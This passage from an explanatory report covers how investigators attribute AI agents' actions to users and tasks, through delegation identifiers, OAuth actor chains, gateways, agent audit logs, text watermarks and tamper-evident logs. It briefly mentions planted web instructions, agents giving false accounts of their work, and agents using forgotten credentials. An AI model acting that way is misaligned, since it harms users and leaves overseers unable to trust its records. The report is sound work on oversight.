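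The breaks were hard to identify even though these were ordinary services, not AI agents. Some calls have no parent because they are independent, such as a nightly clean-up job. The researchers inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to have no parent, all of which looked alike in the record. About 53% had no user request behind them or were deliberately separate, and only 16% were parts of a request that had lost its number. The rest came from configuration problems or from the way the system labelled callers.

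Dang and colleagues distinguish calls made for requests from background calls by rerunning the same workload and comparing it with an idle service. If a call appears only when requests are coming in, it probably belongs to them. Their system then repairs the code. Among 240 repaired calls, the rate of trace breaks fell from 90% to 5%. The repairs fix later traces but leave old ones broken. The method also assumes that the software will do much the same thing when rerun, which is much less safe to assume of an agent.

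### Inferring links from timing and routine

If a service didn't pass the number on, software can try to infer the link from timing. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches each request entering a service with the requests it then sends, using the usual delays between them. It was right more than 90% of the time, even with over 1,500 requests in progress at once. The method relies on different kinds of request having distinct delays. An agent may pause for two seconds or two minutes depending on how much its model writes, so its delays are probably less distinctive.

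Small errors also add up over a long chain. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of five inferred links has a 59% chance of being right throughout. CrossTrace avoids some of this by inferring links only within a service and adding an identifier to the network traffic between services.

Business analysts faced a similar problem long before AI agents. In process mining, they use logs to study how a company handles orders or claims, and some of those logs lack case numbers. Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, group such events into cases by looking for the arrangement that best fits a model of the process, which the analyst has to supply. Requiring a model is reasonable for invoices, which follow a routine, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Retries are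 also a problem because they create loops, and *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (2022) describes some established methods as "very limited" when a process contains loops.

### Two answers that fit the same log

These methods all look for the most plausible answer, but Mishra and Sharad prove that in general the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct one.

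They use "delegation" for a particular grant of authority, so Alice's two requests create two delegations. Let *E* be the set of logged events and *D* the set of delegations. The investigator wants to know the relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E*, which contains the pair (*d*, *e*) whenever event *e* took place under delegation *d*. The log contains the events, their attributes (such as the actor, action and time) and any causal links from traces, but it doesn't contain *R*.

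In their example, one agent working under two delegations at once produced six events. It used Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for internal documents. The last two columns show two ways of assigning the events to the delegations.

| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Read a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| e2 | Read Slack messages | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
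| e3 | Read a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| e4 | Read a Confluence page | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| e5 | Post to Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| e6 | Write a Drive file | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |

The final column separates the Slack events from the others, whereas Mishra and Sharad separate the Drive events in their paper. Their split produces the same groups as the traces, so their printed example doesn't show any ambiguity. Separating the Slack events does show ambiguity, because e4 moves from one delegation to the other.

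How that one event is assigned could matter a great deal, even though the log is identical in both cases. If the Confluence page contained confidential salary plans, the assignment by trace means the task that read them also posted to Slack, and the company may have a leak to investigate, whereas under the assignment by tool that task only wrote a file.

Although e4 has the same trace number as the Slack events, that doesn't prove they fall under the same delegation. A trace shows which step caused which, and authority doesn't always follow the same path. One delegation can cover several searches that start separately and share no trace. A single trace can also contain work under two delegations, for example when an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent with narrower permissions. In a second example from Mishra and Sharad, five events have five different traces. An investigator could count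 one task by grouping the events by time, two by grouping them by tool, or five by grouping them by trace.

The proof extends the example to any log with at least two events. If the events came from two delegations, and nothing in the log depends on how they are divided between the two, then every possible division produces the same log, so nobody can work out the right one from the log. Six events can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and twenty events in more than half a million.

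The result holds when no logged field encodes the delegation. It would not apply if every entry included a reliable task number, or if each task had its own token and every service logged its number.

Mishra and Sharad's theorem rules out certainty, but a good guess may still be possible. The proof concerns only how to assign a fixed set of events, whereas in practice the task influences which events occur. An agent answering a complaint about a late parcel is likely to open that parcel's order, so an investigator can reasonably prefer the assignment in which it did. Other assignments remain logically possible, though some are implausible.

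### How the usual methods did in a simulation

Mishra and Sharad also measured how badly the usual methods fail. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents working with three to seven tools. Between 10% and 40% of users had at least two delegations at the same time, and 60% to 80% of events had trace numbers. Because the events were simulated, they knew the true delegation for each one and could check each method's results against it.

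They ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each. In the first, W1, an agent reads from several systems in parallel and then combines the results. The table gives the medians for W1.

| Method | How it groups events | Recall | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | By trace number, or by session or task number if there is no trace | 0.06 | 1 |
| B1 | By time, using whichever window worked best (5, 30 or 120 seconds) | 1 | 169 |
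| B2 | By trace or session, then merged by time, user, agent and tool | 1 | 1,543 |

Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method finds. With B0, recall is typically 6%, because a typical W1 delegation was spread over 35 causally unconnected groups of events, so any one trace contained only a small part of the work.

Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that remain consistent with the log. B0 has an ambiguity of 1 because it gives only one answer, but that answer leaves out most of the events. B1 and B2 usually find all of a delegation's events, but leave the investigator with 169 or 1,543 possible groupings. These figures seem to count only the groupings that each method's own rules allow, since even twenty events could be grouped in far more ways.

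The perfect recall of B1 and B2 is also less impressive than it looks, because recall doesn't penalise a method for including events from other tasks. A method that grouped the whole day's log together would have a recall of 1 for every delegation without separating any of them. The comparison would be more useful if it also measured how many events each method wrongly included.

The results for W3, in which agents retry failed steps, were similar to those for W1. In W2, where agents start sub-agents, B0 had a median recall of 1. Mishra and Sharad attribute this to the simulation, which happened to produce one connected trace for each delegation. They are inconsistent about which method produced some of the figures. For example, they attribute a median ambiguity of 10,856 for W2 to B1 in their table but to B0 in their text.

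The researchers' own scheme, in which a gateway adds a delegation number to each event as it happens, has a recall and an ambiguity of 1. It succeeds by construction, because the number records the fact that the other methods have to infer. It covers only events that pass through the gateway, and in the simulation only 80% of tool calls did. All of these figures come from simulated tasks that the researchers designed to be difficult, so they can't show how often a real investigation would fail.

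### What an agent's own files can show

Investigators may do better if they can examine the computer the agent ran on. Gruber and Hilgert tested this in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) using OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send email, browse the web and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it known tasks and compared the disk before and after each one.

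OpenClaw's session transcripts were the richest source. Each tool call has an identifier that also appears in its result, and when the agent starts a sub-agent, the transcript records the task and the sub-agent's session number. Because the software saved these links at the time, an investigator can often follow the chain from a user's message, through the agent's reasoning, to a particular action. But in a sub-agent's transcript, the main agent's instructions have the role "user", so someone who saw only that file might think a person had written them.

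Other evidence disappears quickly. OpenClaw deletes run logs more than 24 hours old, usually when the program starts. It may also remove a sub-agent's entry from a separate list an hour after the sub-agent starts. Some log entries show which tools were available to the agent but don't identify the session, so Gruber and Hilgert had to match them to sessions by time.

The model's full input when it chose an action is the hardest thing to recover. OpenClaw doesn't save it, and the memory files that went into it may have changed since. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that text planted to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly, before or during the run. If Alice's agent read an instruction on a web page to promise refunds, and the page's owner then removed it, an investigator could find the page's address in the transcript, open it and see nothing wrong.

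The model's recorded reasoning may not fill this gap. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, which for many leading models is only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model informative, but they cite research showing that models often leave out the cues that influenced their answers.

Running the agent again doesn't recover the missing chain either. Gruber and Hilgert kept every condition they could control the same, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes a change to a file of regular tasks, so an investigator who found no scheduled job couldn't conclude that the user had never asked for a reminder. A rerun can show that an agent is capable of a mistake, but not that it made that mistake on the day in question.

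*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a more ambitious tool that uses recovered files to rebuild the state a failed model was in when it made its decision. This could help explain the failure, if enough of the files survive.

### Finding agents' signatures in the text

Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for example because someone pasted it into a report. The detectors for agent-written commits rely on habits of style. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a hidden signal while the agents write, a method called implicit execution tracing.

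A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and chooses among those with high scores. Under implicit execution tracing, each agent has its own secret key. The key and the preceding token determine small changes to the scores, so the agent chooses some tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, these changes did not significantly affect the accuracy of the agents' answers.

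An auditor who holds every agent's key can then score the finished text against each one. A passage's tokens score above zero on average with the key of the agent that wrote it, and close to zero with the other keys. The auditor averages the scores over a moving window of 64 tokens and looks for the points where the highest-scoring agent changes.

Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations among four, five or six agents arranged in different ways. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. General-purpose language models, working from the text alone, were right less than a third of the time. Older watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, did much better than the language models when the researchers gave each agent its own key. The new method beat the best of these older methods by two to seven percentage points, depending on the setting,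 so most of the benefit seems to come from having a signal at all.

Working out which agent caused a failure is harder. The researchers tested this on transcripts of failed tasks in which people had already identified the agent at fault. They replaced every agent's name with the same generic label and asked a small language model which agent was responsible. When they used the hidden signal to restore the names, the model was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on how they asked, compared with 0% to 4.17% without the signal.

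When every agent had the same name, the model could hardly be expected to name the one at fault, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. That error rate is far too high for assigning blame. A better model might improve the results, because this one found the right agent in only about 33% to 54% of cases even with the original names in place.

The signal has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because it enters the text as the model chooses each token and can't be added later. The agents must also cooperate, and the auditor needs a register of their keys. Later editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by about 5%, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text had a similar effect. Nian and colleagues didn't test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the signal.

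If Alice's company had installed this system, an auditor might be able to tell which paragraphs of the email came from the sub-agent and which the main agent had rewritten. The system would be less reliable for a single sentence, such as the promise of a refund, because it uses a 64-token window. It couldn't recover the blocked draft or the supervisor's approval, since neither is in the email. For this reason, *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, concludes that such recovery cannot be used to check whether an agent followed a policy. It can't repair altered records either. If someone had changed the time of the supervisor's approval in a log, an auditor couldn't recover the original time from the email.

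### What Alice's company could tell the customer

If the company's logs are intact, it can be confident that something using Alice's credentials opened the order at 10:33. It may also be able to rule out some explanations. For example, the credit-note agent can't have opened the order if Alice didn't start that agent until 10:40, or if the agent had no access to the order database. Enough facts like these may leave only one explanation. But the company can only use start times and permissions if it recorded them for each task at the time and kept the records.

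Other evidence can make one explanation much more likely. If the policy check kept a copy of the blocked draft, the draft's quotation from the order is strong evidence that the agent answering the complaint opened it. Alice may also remember whether she opened the order herself. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the complaint agent probably opened the order, though the other agent could have done so.

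Establishing everything the complaint agent did is much harder. To tell the customer that no other task used their details, the company would have to assign every relevant event that morning to the right task, including any that left no entry. Longer analysis won't supply a task field if the logs don't have one. The company would have the same difficulty proving that the agent had opened no other customers' orders.

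How much this matters depends on why the company needs the answer. Its engineers can start fixing the fault once they know which agent probably caused it, because they can test that agent to see whether it mixes up orders again. A manager deciding whether to discipline Alice should want stronger evidence about whether she left the work to an agent. If a regulator asks for a list of every customer whose data the agent read, the company can give only an estimate.

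## What must be recorded at the time for the whole chain to survive?

Alice's company could have given the regulator an exact list if its systems had also saved which task an agent was doing each time it read a customer's order. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which facts to save and which system can save them while the agent is still working.

### Five questions for a record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work backward from the verdict an auditor wants to reach to the evidence it requires. The verdict, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), identifies an action *s*, its context *c*, a finding *ν* that the action complied with or violated a rule, the responsible party or chain *r*, and the protection *σ* against changes to the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

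| Property | The auditor's question | What Alice's log line offers |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | An email went out, but not which one |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Only the last step |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Nothing about approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Only Alice's name |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the evidence? | Nothing; this depends on how the company stores the log |

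A log can record an action and still be of little use. If it lists every database query an agent made but omits the search terms and results, nobody can tell which customers' data the agent read.

The properties depend on one another. An auditor who suspects that someone altered the record can't rely on any of the other answers, and no auditor can test compliance for actions or stages that the record omits. Responsibility is separate from compliance, because a company may be certain that an email broke a rule without knowing who caused it.

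Nian and colleagues also propose measures for these properties, such as the share of relevant actions that the record contains, and let each organisation set its own thresholds. That share is hard to calculate because it requires a count of all relevant actions, including those missing from the record. A company can get such a count by performing known actions in a test, as Datadog did with Copilot Studio, but it rarely has one for a normal working day.

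### How one missing field defeats a rule

Nian and colleagues' result about undecidable rules applies to rules that a computer can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". If a field needed to check the rule is missing from the log entries for every step that could help settle whether it was followed, the answer is undecidable. They call this "not a deep result", but its practical effect is large because a log's designers choose the fields once, for every entry.

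Suppose Alice's company requires a supervisor to approve the exact text of any reply to a complaint. It adds approvals to its log, which now reads:

```
10:41   supervisor   approve      success
10:42   alice        email.send   success
```

These lines could appear whether the tool sent the text that the supervisor had approved or the agent raised the refund from $20 to $200 after the approval. Only the first complies with the rule, but neither line shows which version of the text it refers to. If both lines included a draft number that changed whenever the text did, an auditor could tell which had happened for each new email, though not for the old ones.

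The fields needed to check a rule may differ from case to case. If only refunds above $25 require approval, a log that records amounts but not approvals is enough to show that a $10 refund complied, because it needed no approval. A company therefore has to write down its rules before choosing which fields to log. Checking some rules will still require judgement, since no field can settle whether a reply was courteous.

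### Naming the agent in the token

Nian and colleagues compare inspecting a system before it runs, controlling it while it runs, and reconstructing events afterwards. They find that only controls that operate during the run can both observe real actions and create protected evidence of them.

Recording can start with a credential that names both the agent and its user. The token standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets an agent obtain one. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the user, Alice, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues a new token with both names. If the agent sends only Alice's token, the result can only be impersonation. Alice's token can also include a `may_act` claim naming a party that may act for her, and the server can check the agent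 against it.

In the email example, the agent calls the email tool, and the tool exchanges the token it receives for one that the mail service will accept. The main fields might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "email-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the person whose authority the token carries. The outer `act` (for "actor") names the program now using the token, and the inner one names the program before it. Each further handover adds an outer layer, so the earliest actor is innermost.

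Under the standard, the mail service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, `email-tool`, when deciding whether to accept the email. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can log `support-agent` but can't use `support-agent`'s involvement as a reason to refuse the email. Errors in the inner layers are therefore easy to miss, since a service that discards those layers makes the same access decisions as one that keeps them.

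The token also omits much of what happened. An `act` claim identifies an actor but doesn't give the time of the handover or the actor's own permissions. Like Alice's original token, this one has no task number. The sub-agent is missing because it wrote a draft but didn't send it, so it never needed a token.

A reader also can't tell from `act` which actors are AI systems. The standard's own example of an actor, `admin@example.com`, could be a person. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to classify actors and a way for servers to signal that they support the scheme. The standard also permits nested actors but has no shared rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges, so one server might keep the whole chain and the next only the current actor. To address this, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token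 Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six options, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose to each service. Neither proposal is an adopted standard.

### A gateway that records the task

A gateway between the agent and its tools can record the task number that the token lacks. In the scheme that Mishra and Sharad tested in their simulation, the gateway intercepts tool calls and attaches a delegation identifier to each one. For Alice's two requests, it could work like this:

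1. Alice asks one agent to answer the complaint, and the gateway creates delegation D1 in her name. Her request for a credit note becomes D2.
2. The complaint agent starts a sub-agent. The gateway creates D1.1 for it and records D1 as the parent.
3. The sub-agent asks to read an order. The gateway logs the agent, the delegation, the action, the order number and the trace number.
4. The gateway passes the request to the order database.

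If the sub-agent opened the other customer's order at 10:33, the entry will show D1.1. The company can then tell the customer which task opened the order without comparing times or ruling out the credit-note agent. To answer the regulator, it can search for every order that an agent read under D1 or any delegation descended from it.

Because authority and cause can follow different paths, Mishra and Sharad keep two graphs. One connects events by cause, and the other connects each delegation to the delegations created under it. The second graph can't contain loops, so a search for any delegation's descendants always has a definite answer.

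Tools also use different names for similar actions, so a search across several tools is unreliable. The scheme translates these names into four basic verbs: read, write, share and invoke. Optional labels can show how sensitive a document was or whether the agent shared it outside the company. None of this requires the gateway to store prompts or the contents of documents.

Mishra and Sharad argue that adding a delegation number to existing traces would not be enough. Someone must control who can create the numbers and must tie each one to an authenticated person or service. Otherwise an agent could label its work for D1 as work for D2. A blank delegation field could mean either that no delegation existed or that the system lost the information. If the gateway writes "unknown" when it can't identify the delegation, nobody will mistake the gap for proof that Alice did the work herself.

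Such checks don't have to slow an agent down much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Routing every tool through the gateway is probably the larger burden.

### When the chain leaves the company

A company can't put its gateway in front of another company's agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Even if all three operators keep good logs, the traveller can't find out whose agent made the mistake unless someone can connect those logs.

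Their draft proposes that users' software, agents and services each keep their own records, and that every request carry an "audit context" linking those records. The context includes a number identifying the whole workflow, a reference to the preceding event, the current actor and the party it acts for. The draft defines four kinds of record, which could cover the flight as follows.

| Kind of record | What it captures | In the flight example |
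|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The traveller asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The traveller's agent asks the agency's agent to book, up to $300 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The traveller raises the limit to $400 |
| Action | What took effect at a tool or service | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

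A service should record the request it received, not the agent's report of that request. This guards against an agent's false account of its own work. If the airline recorded a request for business class, the agency's agent couldn't credibly claim to have asked for the cheapest seat.

The draft's sample records happen to show why changes in permission need their own entries. The samples all have the same workflow number. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, apparently with permission. In another, a user grants that permission at 10:02, and until then the agent had permission only to read the calendar. The samples illustrate formats and probably aren't meant to tell a single story. In a real log, though, these records would mean that either the agent acted before it had permission or one of the records was wrong. An ordinary log line for the calendar event would not show the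 problem.

The draft is also inconsistent about a token's `sub` field. According to its text, `sub` should be the user when the user is a person, as in Alice's token, but in the sample token `sub` is the agent. The draft describes its field names as placeholders, so a later draft may well correct this. If some companies followed the text and others followed the sample, though, a service that logged only `sub` would name the person in some entries and the agent in others.

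Linking records across companies could also show the airline which agents had worked on the request and roughly how large the workflow was. The draft suggests replacing the chain with an opaque number when a request leaves a company. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (first version, May 2026), only the originating company keeps the key to that number. This protects the traveller's privacy, but an investigator needs that company's cooperation as well as the airline's.

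### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Individuals can submit drafts to it, and these expire after six months unless someone renews them. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the current version of their draft on 7 September 2026. It is still an individual draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

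*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) sought more formal backing by requesting an IETF session that could lead to a working group. It argued that existing logs, traces and authorization systems each capture part of what happens, but can't connect a user's intent to the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Work on the format can continue, but a company that adopts it now may have to change it later.

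NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked what information is essential to an agent's identity and whether that information should be fixed or depend on the task. The answers will affect whether a log contains a general name such as `support-agent` or an identifier that distinguishes Alice's two jobs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

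NIST has since given general advice in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, which argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system operating them. It warns that an agent running commands under a person's local account undermines non-repudiation. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In mid-November, the project was still collecting comments and had not yet produced a draft project description.

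Companies can give agents separate identities before this work is finished. NIST's August post says existing standards support short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. An agreed way to link one company's records to another's is further off. NIST also expects consumer services to be more difficult, because shops and banks have little control over their customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people.

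### A working example at GitHub

GitHub already links some agent actions to the person who started them and to a log of the agent's work. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* gives example values for the main fields, which together would form an entry like this:

```
action:            pull_request.create
actor_is_agent:    true
agent_session_id:  012345a6-b7c8-9012-de3f-45gh678i9012
user:              octocat
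```

A reader can see that an agent opened the pull request, that the user `octocat` initiated it, and which session to check for details.

Code histories can now contain a similar link. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that commits by its cloud agent have included an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer since March 2026. Someone who finds a strange line of code can go from the commit to the session log and look for the reason for the change. The trailer is useful only while the session log exists, and a later edit to the commit message could remove the link.

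GitHub can do this because it runs the agent, the repository and the log. The coding agent on Ben's laptop commits with Ben's credentials and gets no such link. The session number also has the weakness Mishra and Sharad identified, because GitHub's main fields don't include a parent session. They don't include an approval either.

For some large customers, GitHub is also testing a stream of users' requests to Copilot and the responses they receive. If a record is too large, GitHub shortens it and sets the `truncated` field to "true". Readers can then see that text is missing, just as "unknown" lets them see that a delegation is missing.

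### Alice's email, recorded in full

By combining these methods, Alice's company could replace its single line with ten linked entries. The last column gives the number of the event that led to each entry.

| No. | Time | Actor | Delegation | Event | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:31 | Alice | Creates D1 | Asks the support agent to answer complaint 5512 | – |
| 2 | 10:32 | Support agent | D1 | Reads the case file | 1 |
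| 3 | 10:32 | Support agent | Creates D1.1 | Starts a sub-agent to write the reply | 2 |
| 4 | 10:33 | Sub-agent | D1.1 | Reads order 8841, which belongs to another customer | 3 |
| 5 | 10:35 | Sub-agent | D1.1 | Submits draft 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 10:35 | Policy check | D1.1 | Blocks draft 1 for containing another customer's data | 5 |
| 7 | 10:38 | Support agent | D1 | Submits draft 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 10:38 | Policy check | D1 | Passes draft 2 | 7 |
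| 9 | 10:41 | Supervisor | None | Approves draft 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 10:42 | Email tool | D1 | Sends draft 2 | 9 |

The last event corresponds to the original log line, `alice, email.send, 10:42, success`. Its full entry might be:

```
event:          10
time:           10:42
actor:          email-tool
acting for:     support-agent, session 7f3c
on behalf of:   alice
delegation:     D1
permissions:    read cases, read orders, send email
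action:         email.send
object:         draft 2, to customer 3107
result:         accepted by mail server
follows:        event 9
```

The actor field now contains the program that sent the email, and Alice appears as the person it acted for. The support agent has its own field, with a session number that leads to its transcript. The delegation distinguishes this email from the credit note, and the permissions show what the agent could do at the time. The object field identifies both the text and the recipient. "Accepted by mail server" is more precise than "success".

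The supervisor's entry needs a field of its own for what was on the screen:

```
event:          9
time:           10:41
actor:          supervisor-12
action:         approve
object:         draft 2
shown:          complaint 5512, draft 2
follows:        event 8
```

The approval software should fill in the `shown` field, because it controls what appears on the screen. The field lists neither draft 1 nor the fact that the policy check blocked it, so an investigator can tell that the supervisor approved the email without seeing either on that screen. The field doesn't show whether the supervisor read draft 2, but events 9 and 10 have the same draft number, which is enough to settle whether the company followed its rule about approving the exact text.

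The company would also have to keep the two drafts. An investigator could then see that the sub-agent added the promise of a refund in draft 1 and that the support agent left it in draft 2. Alice's request didn't mention a refund, and the supervisor approved a text that promised one. These records are a much fairer basis for deciding who should answer for the promise than Alice's name alone.

The mail service could enforce the agent's permission to send email, but it couldn't control what the email promised. If a company rule limits agents' refund offers to $25, the entries above are not enough to check it, because none has a field for the amount. Someone would have to read the draft, or the company could require agents to enter any refund in a separate field and check that the field matched the text.

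No single system could write all ten entries. The gateway can record the tool calls, the approval software can record the supervisor's decision, and the mail service can record whether it accepted the message. They must all use the same delegation and draft numbers, or the company will again have several accurate logs that nobody can join.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

If the sub-agent had opened order 8841 in a web browser where Alice was logged in, the gateway would have no entry for event 4, and the order database would show only `alice`. The company could look for database reads with no matching gateway entry, but that search would also return every order Alice had opened herself.

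Even moderate gaps can leave few tasks fully recorded. If each tool call had an independent 80% chance of passing through the gateway, the share in Mishra and Sharad's simulation, about 11% of ten-call tasks would have a complete record. Real gaps are more likely to cluster around particular tools, so some tasks would have complete records while others would be missing whole stages.

A company can reduce the problem by keeping the database credentials in the gateway and giving the agent none of its own. NIST also suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Both measures depend on the company controlling its other credentials. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find and use a forgotten one.

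### Services that ignore the extra fields

The chain can also break at the receiving service. The mail service might accept a token that lists Alice, the email tool and the support agent, but log only `alice`. Some services don't use OAuth tokens. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the IETF proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a browser cookie or an API key (a fixed code that identifies a program's account).

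The mail service can preserve the whole chain without interpreting it. If it stores a unique number from the request beside its own entry, an investigator can use that number to find the full record in the gateway's log. Without the number, the investigator has to match the two logs by time.

This depends on the service being willing to keep an honest record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. In the flight example, the airline could keep no record of the fare the agency's agent requested. The agency's log would then be the main evidence, and the agency has an interest in the outcome.

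### Authority without intent

A record can show that an agent acted under Alice's authority without showing that she wanted the result. Suppose the support agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to promise refunds. The record would still attribute the email to D1, on behalf of Alice. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit. Their scheme assigns manipulated and mistaken actions to the delegation under which they occurred, and leaves intent to be established from other evidence.

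Kühlewind and Birkholz go further and want users to express their intent in a form that an auditor can verify, such as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant of authority. This means keeping the user's words, which Mishra and Sharad's scheme avoids. An auditor could then compare Alice's request with the email and see that she hadn't asked for a refund.

Her words might still not settle what she meant. "Answer this complaint" could reasonably include offering the company's usual compensation for a late delivery, and Alice may not have thought about that when she typed the request. She could have written "offer up to $20", but people delegate partly to avoid spelling out every decision. Similarly, the traveller's word "cheap" is enough to establish that a business-class ticket was a mistake, but not whether the agent should have paid $240 for a direct flight when one with a stop cost $180.

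## Who should keep the record, what should it hold, and how is it protected from change?

The ten linked entries for Alice's email would settle most questions about it, as long as nobody changed them afterwards. If the refund turns out to be a costly mistake, the supervisor who approved the email might want someone else's name in event 9, and the company might want the record of the blocked draft deleted. If the entries are in an ordinary database, an administrator can edit them without leaving any sign of the change.

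Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes on four levels.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can check entries without relying on the original system |

Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks the removal of old ones. Its reliability depends on the people who run it, because an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

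### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The last three events in Alice's case might look like this, with made-up hashes of four characters. (SHA-256, a common method, gives 64.)

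| Event | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Policy check passes draft 2 | 5c20 | 71be |
| 9 | Supervisor-12 approves draft 2 | 71be | e04d |
| 10 | Email tool sends draft 2 | e04d | 93a7 |

Suppose supervisor-12 changes the name in event 9 to supervisor-15. The hash of event 9 becomes 2f88, but event 10 still contains the old hash, e04d. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch and know that someone has tampered with the log at that point, but they won't know what the entry originally contained.

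To hide the change, the supervisor would have to put 2f88 into event 10, which would change event 10's hash to, say, b615. In a longer log, the supervisor would have to correct every later entry the same way, but a computer can do that in moments. The rewritten chain would then be as consistent as the original.

A chain also leaves the end of the log unprotected. If someone deletes event 10, the last entry, events 8 and 9 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a chained log, notes that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that, in a test, its checks caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

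### Signatures and outside witnesses

The company can add a digital signature to each entry using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The supervisor could recalculate the hashes but couldn't sign the altered entries without the private key.

The company has the key, however, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Level 3 protects against intruders and most employees, but a customer who is suing the company has more reason to worry about the company itself. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because, as Nian and colleagues note, a late signature can't show that nobody altered the log beforehand.

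The remedy is to give a fingerprint of the log to someone the company doesn't control. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that does this. An outside "witness" periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness holds "10 entries, 93a7", a rewritten log that ends in b615 won't match, and neither will a log with only nine entries. The witness doesn't need to see the entries themselves. But the company can still rewrite anything it has added since its last report to the witness without being detected.

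The four levels have no place for a witness, although against a dishonest company it adds more protection than a signature does.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these protections and measures them. The recorder saves eight kinds of information about each action: what the agent proposed, which policies a program checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had used, which software versions were running and who delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

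The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches of 100. It hashes the events in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The recorder links the final hash to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To prove later that event 9 was in its batch, the company would need to show only that event's record and about seven hashes, so the other 99 events could stay private.

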